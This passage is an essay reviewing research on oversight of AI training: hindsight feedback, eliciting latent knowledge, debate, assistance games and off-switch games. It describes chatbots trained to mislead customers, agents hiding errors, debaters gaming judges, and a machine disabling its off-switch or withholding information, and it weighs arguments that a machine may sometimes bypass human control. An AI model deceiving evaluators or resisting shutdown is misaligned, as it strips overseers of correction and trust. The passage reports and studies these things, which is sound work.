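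A cautious compromise would be to give systems no reward for changing people unless someone has asked to learn or change. The casino would then have no reason to cultivate gamblers, but the piano teacher could keep teaching. A person's requests can still conflict without any manipulation. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both wishes are her own, so even an assistant with no incentive to influence her would have to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that systems can learn to make such choices acceptably, because people often manage, without a general theory, to help friends who change their minds.

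## Would better-informed judges close the gap?

A system that gains nothing from influencing people can still be rewarded for work they wrongly believe is good. The direct remedy is to give evaluators more information before they judge, most simply by asking them later.

### Feedback after the consequences

When a customer rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat, the rating reflects how well they expect their new television to suit them. That expectation depends on beliefs the assistant has shaped throughout the chat. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see the real or simulated consequences before giving their judgment.

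Let z be the customer's state of mind after the chat and s the true state of the world, including which features each television has. U(s, z) is the value the customer can then expect to get. An immediate rating reflects

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states the customer thinks possible after the chat.

A rating given after a simulated outcome reflects

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states that a separate simulator thinks possible.

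The assistant's words still affect the result of the second formula, because they influence what the customer buys. But if the simulator is not given the chat, they cannot affect how the purchase turns out. For example, if the assistant calls a blurry screen sharp, the customer will expect a better screen, but the simulated screen will still be blurry.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to deceive, because nothing the assistant says can change the simulator's mistakes. This is right about sales talk, but an assistant can also benefit from a mistake it cannot change. If the simulator wrongly treats one brand as unbreakable, training will reward steering customers to that brand.

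In their main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, while the customer has to ask. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature they need scores −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product is $400 scores 0.8.

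The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger Llama model playing both the customer and the simulator. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the three televisions had one, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

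Two hundred people recruited online then tried the trained chatbots, half using each version. They decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating before the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
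| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference. Those ratings had no detectable correlation with how well the customer had done when the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, but they did correlate when it was trained on hindsight feedback. Hindsight training therefore also made people's first impressions more reliable.

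People tested the chatbots in this study, but a language model made all the training judgments, and real evaluators may react differently to simulated outcomes. The purchases were also unusually easy to judge because each customer had a stated requirement that the product either met or did not. Decisions about a career or a marriage can't be checked this way, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulation. Training on shopping carried over to some extent to other tests. On one benchmark, average accuracy on questions that tend to elicit made-up answers rose from 44% to 50%, but a measure of sycophancy hardly changed, from 0.685 to 0.667.

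Feedback on real consequences doesn't require a simulator, but it is slow to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, and asks again when an email on a similar subject arrives. Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant, an estate agent, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed.

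The drop in trust had a p-value of 0.045, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating, so the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. More than two thirds of the conversations they captured were about homework, and the email showed only that something related might have happened. The study is useful mainly as evidence that developers could collect such ratings in ordinary life. Nobody has yet trained a model on this extension's ratings.

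Waiting also doesn't help a person whose wants have changed in the meantime, like the new phone's owner. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a false belief may never learn the fact that refutes it.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

Where evaluators cannot see more, the training algorithm might correct for what they missed. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that if an algorithm had information that evaluators had mistaken the robot hand's position for a grasp, it could reward actual grasping instead, as they intended.

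Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is not always enough to infer their values. In the earlier installation example, a success message looked the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. Suppose the user thinks that one in ten success messages comes from an agent that hid errors. The table gives the user's true values and a rival set that I made up to fit the same feedback.

| What happened | What the user sees | True value | Rival value |
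|---|---|---|---|
| Success, working openly | Success message | 10 | 9 |
| Success, with errors hidden | Success message | 9 | 18 |
| Failure, working openly | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Failure, with errors hidden | Blank log | −6 | −6 |

Under the true values, a success message is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 to the user. Under the rival values, it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 18, which is also 9.9. The other two logs are also worth the same under both sets, so a user with the rival values would make the same choices. But the best behaviour for the agent differs between the two sets. If attempts succeed half the time, open work is worth 2.5 and hiding errors 1.5 under the true values, while under the rival values open work is worth 2 and hiding errors 6. An algorithm that learned the rival values would therefore train the agent to hide errors, and more comparisons would not correct it.

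Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let G be the true value of every possible course of events, and let B be the user's beliefs, written as a table that turns those values into values for logs. The user's choices reveal BG, up to a constant. If some other function G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, then B(G + G′) = BG, and no choice the user makes can distinguish G + G′ from G. In the example, G′ is −1 for an open success, 9 for a hidden one and 0 for everything else. The theorem holds that the value functions that fit all the feedback are exactly those of the form

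G + G′ + a constant, where BG′ = 0 and G′ is itself a sum of rewards for single states.

The researchers call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs is enough to recover what the user values.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, and corrected training found it in three. Two of these successes came from the example in which the agent can turn on detailed logs. Success is expected in theory there, because the requirement that values add up over states rules out every rival interpretation of the feedback. The other two cases involved hidden errors and ambiguous feedback. In one, the agent still learned to hide errors. In the other, it correctly learned to leave a difficult installation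 alone, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. They also construct a case with ambiguity in which the correction can do harm, because some of the value functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than uncorrected training would.

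Writing down the beliefs is also difficult because no one forms a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of its features' values. For example, a kitchen robot's owner might rate its work each evening. She gives it 4 when she believes it has washed the dishes and broken nothing, and 1 when she believes it has washed the dishes but broken a glass, so a broken glass has a value of −3. One evening the robot breaks two glasses, hides the pieces and washes nothing. She doesn't notice the missing glasses and rates the evening 0, but the algorithm can calculate that it was worth −6 by her own standards.

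The calculation works because she once believed that a glass had been broken. If she never had, no number of ratings would reveal how much she minds a broken glass. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete when its ambiguity is zero. The model is guaranteed to be complete if adding and subtracting the person's beliefs in suitable amounts can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur.

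Developers also don't know which features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré suggest starting from the much larger set of concepts inside a big AI model, and they prove that it can replace the person's own set if two conditions hold. The person's features and beliefs must be expressible as weighted sums from the larger set, and the larger model must itself be complete. Enlarging the set makes the first condition easier to meet but can make the second harder, because a richer set of concepts can leave more rival values that fit the same ratings. In one of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The feedback is ambiguous until the algorithm also assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

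All of this is theory, and the proposal to use an AI model's concepts is preliminary. It also assumes that the algorithm has accurate data about what happened, so something has to record two broken glasses on an evening when the owner saw none.

### Asking the system what it knows

The robot may be the only one that knows about the broken glasses. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows but they cannot see.

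Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them. Some plans would keep the diamond safe, but plans that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera can produce videos that look just as good. If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera, it must in some form represent the tampering. The researchers therefore propose adding a reporter, a part of the network that can draw on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

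Two very different reporters would pass the most obvious kind of training, which uses questions about scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers, in the hope that the reporter will also answer honestly about harder ones. One is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

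Suppose people label 1,000 simple scenes and get every label right. The direct translator and the human simulator both score 1,000, so training on these labels does not favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. If people get five labels wrong, the direct translator scores 995, while the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and still scores 1,000. Correcting the labels therefore removes the human simulator's advantage but does not give the direct translator one. In a scene where a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. A system rewarded through the human simulator's answers can therefore still gain by producing a convincing picture.

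More cameras would help, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend having many. But they do not want to depend on the cameras, because the system would still search for plans that look good on every camera, and a capable enough system might find one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses favouring a direct translator over a human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer for every scene that looks the same, while a direct translator's answers change with the hidden facts, so the bonus should favour the translator. But a reporter could also earn the bonus by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers would vary, but the variation would have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond.

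Christiano and his co-authors reject a method if they can think of a single plausible scenario in which it fails. Even so, training might well produce the direct translator in practice, and they find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

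The same doubt applies to tests of whether today's models report their work truthfully. In OpenAI's broken-search test, for example, the graders knew the search had failed. A model that passes may be disclosing what it knows, or it may have learned to disclose what graders tend to find out. We could tell which only from cases where the graders are mistaken and someone else knows the truth.

### Critics and debates

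A second AI system can instead point out flaws in the first one's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up with the models they check.

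In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. Proponents hope that each system will have a reason to expose the other's false claims, and that false claims will be harder to defend than true ones.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody replies. The test set contained 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which measures how well they recognised both right and wrong answers.

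| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gains for the gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair are indistinguishable from zero. In the other three pairs, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to give more of them, while failing to reward a right one only slows its learning.

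In the pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. Once there was a critic, those judges also did much less checking of their own and treated its objections as testimony to be summed up. It is reasonable to hypothesize that these differences explain the results, but five pairs are too few to confirm it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique would take less computation and work about as well.

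*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that human judges also became more accurate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether a 1970s American policy restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of participants who instead questioned a single AI consultant, assigned to argue for one of the answers, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

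The comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage. The debate group started ten points lower, with more mistakes to correct, and the two groups finished about nine points apart. Elasky and colleagues also warn that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend answers it does not believe. In addition, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting did better, at 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Such a judge is much better than a misinformed one, but a system trained on the verdicts would still receive reward for a large share of its false claims.

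AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. These results matter for current training, which already relies partly on AI feedback. In panels of similar judges, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In more diverse panels, minority judges who were wrong gave up their answers more often.

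These experiments tested judges with debaters that had not been trained to win. Training debaters to win gives each one a reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as its opponent's errors. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained debaters. Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to game the judge. Kenton and others found less gaming of the reward under debate training than under ordinary training on AI feedback. Together, these results suggest that having an opponent reduces the incentive to look good but does not remove it.

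Critics may help most when the evaluator cannot see everything. In earlier experiments, debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and debate helped. When the judge could read the passage too, the advantage shrank. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the gain came from debaters supplying evidence rather than reasoning better. A user who cannot see an error message lacks evidence, and a critic with access to the machine could provide the message. The user would still need some way to check that it is genuine.

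*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This is easier for the judge than weighing two persuasive speeches. The method depends on the disagreement containing such points, which is likely for a computer program but doubtful for advice on whether to leave a job.

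### When nobody has been deceived

Evaluators could still approve bad plans even if these aids worked so well that they never held a false belief about what a system had done or planned to do. King Midas understood and meant his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold, but he did not consider that this would include his food. People often fail to ask about effects they would care about as soon as someone mentioned them. They also judge plans by measures that are easy to defend in a meeting, or become attached to a proposal and explain away its problems.

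A system that searches for the plan people like best will tend to find plans that exploit these weaknesses. It can do this without lying, since a well-chosen selection of facts can make a bad idea appealing, and without intending to manipulate anyone, since the search itself favors such plans.

Even when the judges are equally good, the size of the gap depends on how many plans the system searches. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has an appealing flaw, so that people rate it 10 when it is worth −10, and that they never rate a sound plan above 6. If people choose their favourite from 10 plans, the chance that they pick a flawed one is about 1%. If a system picks people's favourite from 10,000 plans, it will almost certainly pick a flawed one.

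A plan that well-informed people honestly approved can still be bad in the sense that it conflicts with most of the other evidence about what they value, such as how they live, what they think after living with the plan for a year, and what the people who know them would have expected. Their approval on one afternoon can conflict with this other evidence even if no perfectly informed version of them exists. Search makes such conflicts more likely because it optimises only for that approval.

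Plans that leave decisions for later are especially hard to judge. The trustees of a charity for the blind might approve a proposal to let an AI system study ethics and revise the charity's aims every year. Even if they understand each step and nobody misleads them, they don't know what aims the procedure will produce. If the same procedure would turn a donkey sanctuary and an opera house into identical organisations within ten years, then the trustees' original aims make no difference to the result.

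The best reply is that people with an honest and knowledgeable system can ask it about these dangers. The trustees could ask what they would most regret about the proposal, what its fiercest critic would say, and which other charities would end up with the same aims. Hindsight simulation would also help, since simulating one meal would have persuaded Midas to give up his wish. People can also use their approval only to veto plans produced in some other way, instead of having a system search for whatever they will approve, and they can approve a plan one reversible step at a time.

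I find this reply convincing for most of what people now ask of AI systems. Someone choosing among three itineraries can ask a few questions and change the booking later. The reply is weaker when a system has searched through thousands of plans and the chosen one cannot be undone. It also requires more of the system than honesty. Any answer to "What would we regret?" leaves out countless true facts, and the system can tell which omissions matter only if it already understands much of what the trustees care about. If its developers trained it to give answers that trustees find satisfying, its account of their likely regrets came from the same kind of search that produced the plan.

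## Does uncertainty about what people want protect against false success?

Even an honest system can mislead people if its developers trained it to satisfy them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead proposes a machine whose only goal is to achieve what the person wants, but which starts out not knowing what that is and learns about it from what the person says and does. The person's approval is then evidence of what they want, as a thermometer reading is evidence of how warm a room is. Holding a match under the thermometer would benefit someone paid according to the reading, but not someone who wants a warm room.

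### A shared goal that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, turned this idea into a mathematical model, the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Its payoff is the person's actual reward, whether or not anyone can see that reward.

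In one of their examples, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.48. If she worked alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. A machine that began with every θ equally likely would infer from this that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine can infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her teaching and the machine's learning both increase the total reward, although neither is rewarded directly.

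### Why fooling the person gains nothing

Suppose a machine has a plan that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. It shows her the plan, and if she refuses, the result is worth 0. She judges both good and bad plans correctly 90% of the time, so she approves 58% of such plans, and the average value of all plans shown, counting refusals as 0, is 5. If the machine can make every plan look good, she approves all of them and the average value falls to 2.

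A system that maximises approval will do this, as we saw with training that maximises apparent value, but a machine in an assistance game will not, because it would lose her help in stopping bad plans. It gains by informing her instead. If a clearer presentation raised her accuracy to 95%, the average value would rise to 5.5. The machine also learns nothing about the plan from faked approval, because she would approve whether or not the plan was good, so the chance that it is good stays at 60%.

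*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to installing a program. The assistant tries to install it on a remote computer where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should skip it and get 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to turn logging on, which reveals the kind of failure that RLHF can teach an agent to hide.

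### When is it worth asking?

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine can act on its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person switch it off. The constructed plan above is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if the machine acts alone. Asking a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops every bad plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. A machine that is certain of its plan gains nothing by asking, and loses if the person might refuse by mistake.

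Real judges make mistakes. If the person wrongly refuses good plans at rate f and wrongly accepts bad ones at rate e, asking is worth

6 − 6f − 4e.

When both rates equal r, asking is worth 6 − 10r, which drops below 2, the value of acting, once r passes 40%. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, asking is worth 10p − 10r and acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p). The machine should therefore ask only if r is below 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong.

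A machine is sometimes right to bypass human control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. But a machine that can bypass a toddler will also bypass a sensible adult if it is overconfident or underrates her judgment. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems with models that ignore their own uncertainty. However, a machine that is too unsure of what people want can do little for them.

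Even a small chance of misunderstanding a person's answer can make asking worse than acting without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant called Rob that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5. These numbers imply that asking is worse if Rob mistakes yes for no, and no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

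Neth adds that the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs perfectly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general.

Private information can also undermine deference. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, even the best assistant to a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids being switched off if it knows things that she does not. Suppose an assistant is cancelling its owner's order for a heater because it has read a safety recall that she hasn't seen. She may reasonably try to stop it, given what she knows. If the assistant can show her the recall, it has good reason to do so, but if it can't, cancelling the order anyway may be better by her own standards.

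### When an ideal assistant hides things

An assistant that shares the person's goal may also have reason to show her less. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions work with her other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever she picks will work.

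Each removal on its own deprives her of information. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, because it shows her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not deprive her of information. If the assistant could send her messages freely, it would not need to remove anything.

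An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, and cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processing and a little about the brand of its processor. If neither machine is built for graphics, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them appear to be a graphics machine, her choice reveals her stronger preference, which the assistant can use when it later chooses for her. It could ask her instead, but asking before every decision would be tiresome.

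Finally, less information can make a decision easier. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal chance. A long manual gives the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so its reader knows only that this setting is worth 4 on average. If people choose according to the logistic formula used in RLHF, the average result is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary does better because people often choose wrongly when they know the difference is small.

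Such interference is benign if the assistant has the right goal and the person knows its rule for withholding information. She may then be less certain about the world, but Emmons and colleagues show that she can still form well-calibrated beliefs, so that what she thinks 70% likely happens 70% of the time. The summary easily passes this test. The mislabelled computer passes only if she knows that labels may be false, and then she might not choose as the assistant expects.

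An outside observer can't easily tell whether interference is benign, because an assistant that favoured a sponsor's products would also produce a short list. A well-meaning assistant can also hide too much. In a simulation with five products, when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect choosing for her. An assistant that wrongly believed she chose almost at random would do the same. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they withhold something and let users override them.

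### What behaviour cannot show

An assistance game protects people only if the machine interprets their behaviour correctly. The student who asks for blunt criticism but keeps going back for praise may really want either one. Everything she does fits both explanations, but a good assistant would be blunt if she wants criticism and kind if she wants praise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer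 knows what she would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists usually do, fails here because a sensible account of the student's values and weaknesses is more complicated than at least three alternatives. She could value whatever she does at each moment and be perfectly rational, value nothing and just behave that way, or hate everything she does and always pick the worst option. Reversing both the values and the planner in the sensible account also gives a theory that is about as simple, but under which she wants the opposite.

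Developers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which they can't get from observation alone. One example is that people who call their own choice a mistake usually mean it. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. Developers can start from these, but they can't tell from the student's behaviour whether they have chosen the right ones.

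A machine in an assistance game can still produce false success if it makes a wrong assumption about its evaluators. If it assumes that the robot hand's evaluators could see the whole scene, it will conclude that they like the hand in front of the camera and will put it there to help them. Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can also be seen as a way of solving an assistance game. Protection against false success therefore depends on whether the machine correctly models what the evaluator believes.

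Other errors affect whether the machine accepts correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model omits something the person values, and more obedient if the model includes irrelevant features. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in the reward function can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues that obedience should depend on something smaller and easier to check, such as one verified module.

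*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a correct model of a rational person can leave doubt about their goal when one action suits several goals. Suppose a host thinks it equally likely that a guest wants tea and that the guest would be just as happy with coffee. The first kind of guest always reaches for the kettle, and the second does so half the time. Seeing the guest reach for the kettle therefore raises the probability of the first goal from one half to only two thirds. The guest could remove the doubt by choosing an action for what it reveals, as the woman did with the paperclip and the staple.

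The model also assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a machine can be uncertain about which values a person has, but not about whether she has any consistent set of values. The machine will search for an informed answer to whether someone should become a monk or a banker even if none exists. θ is also fixed in the original game, so the game cannot represent the customer whose wishes the phone salesman changed.

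### Does deference end once the machine has learned enough?

A machine that asks only when r is below 1 − p will ask less often as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure that its plans are good, it should overrule anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, develops this into an objection to relying on uncertainty to keep machines under control.

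Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has narrowed down what people want to two equally likely possibilities. A compromise between them would be worth 50, and people left to themselves would achieve 60. If these were the only options, the machine should let people switch it off. But it would do better still if it could avoid shutdown, find out which possibility is correct and achieve 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in their paper. If the machine has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

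This is most dangerous when the machine's way of interpreting evidence leads it to the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes a hypothetical machine that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it to stop, and point out that it doesn't yet know which colour they like. It asks, they answer red, and it carries on with red paperclips. The machine was genuinely uncertain, but only about the colour. Arbital adds that a machine whose goal differs from ours has a reason to create false success by making us believe that things are going better than they are.

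In comments published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that a method for learning values is much easier to write down than the values themselves, just as it is easier to write a square-root algorithm than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation raised the objection, agreed that this was progress towards a machine that would not need correcting. But he said it did not help with a machine that did need correcting, because that machine would still extract the information it needed and then pursue the wrong goal. Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, because it would start with weak assumptions and become more certain only gradually.

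The objection is weaker if the machine's initial beliefs give the truth some probability and it interprets the evidence correctly. It would then resist shutdown only when it had good reason to think that shutdown would be bad for people by their own standards. People would still have lost control, which they may value for its own sake, but θ could include that value too. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers can write down a correct way to interpret behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that more data will not correct a wrong one. Uncertainty is most useful while a machine still has much to learn and people can still correct its model of them.

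### From small games to large models

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved from games with fewer than 20 possible goals to one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft without seeing the design. Each correct action earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

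With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero predicts the person's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to search ahead, as AlphaZero does in board games. A simulated builder working alone completed 70.8% of a house in 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the builder completed 79.8% in 158 actions, and the assistant did 27% of the building. The assistant trained with the best version of the standard method did 7.2% of the building.

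Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

These results show that a machine can be useful while it is unsure of the goal. They provide little evidence about false success, because both players could see every block and the training program knew the true design when it awarded points. People who evaluate chatbots often have neither advantage. The assistant also trained with a simulated person based on human play, and if the simulation was poor, the assistant could have learned to misread real players.

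*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to a person and a machine who play repeatedly and must learn to communicate. It gives efficient algorithms for both, with a guarantee on their total reward relative to a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have received.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games instead of RLHF to train language models, for example as AI programming partners. For a coding task, θ could be a set of tests that the program should pass. The assistant would not see the tests and would have to infer them from the user's requests and corrections. This would reward it for asking a question when a request is ambiguous, which RLHF on single answers discourages. But the tests would still have to capture what the user wants, which they failed to do when Wen and colleagues used two easy tests to train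 a model to write programs.

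## Should the target be something other than preferences?

In an assistance game, the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. Most of the other remedies keep that goal and are meant to identify preferences more accurately or stop systems from changing them. Some philosophers and AI researchers would prefer another target, such as people's interests or the standards of a good assistant. Changing the target helps prevent false success only if someone can tell whether a system has met the new one.

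An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A teacher plans to leave her job and put her savings of £50,000 into a café. She expects to open 26 days a month, sell 300 coffees a day and make £1.50 on each after ingredients. That would bring in £11,700 a month, and her rent and wages would be £10,000. But the other cafés on the street sell only about 150 a day. At that rate she would bring in £5,850, lose £4,150 a month and run out of savings in about a year. The night before she resigns, she pastes the plan into a chatbot that can look up the other cafés' sales, and writes, "Tell me this is going to work."

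### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI system could aim at. The table applies them to the teacher.

| Target | What the chatbot does | What someone would need to know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tells her the café will work | What she typed |
| Expressed intentions | Works out whether she wants comfort or a last check of the plan, and provides it | What she meant |
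| Revealed preferences | Praises the plan, if she usually goes back to advisers who encourage her | What her past choices show about her |
| Informed preferences | Tells her about the other cafés, if she would want to know | What she would want if she had all the facts and reasoned well |
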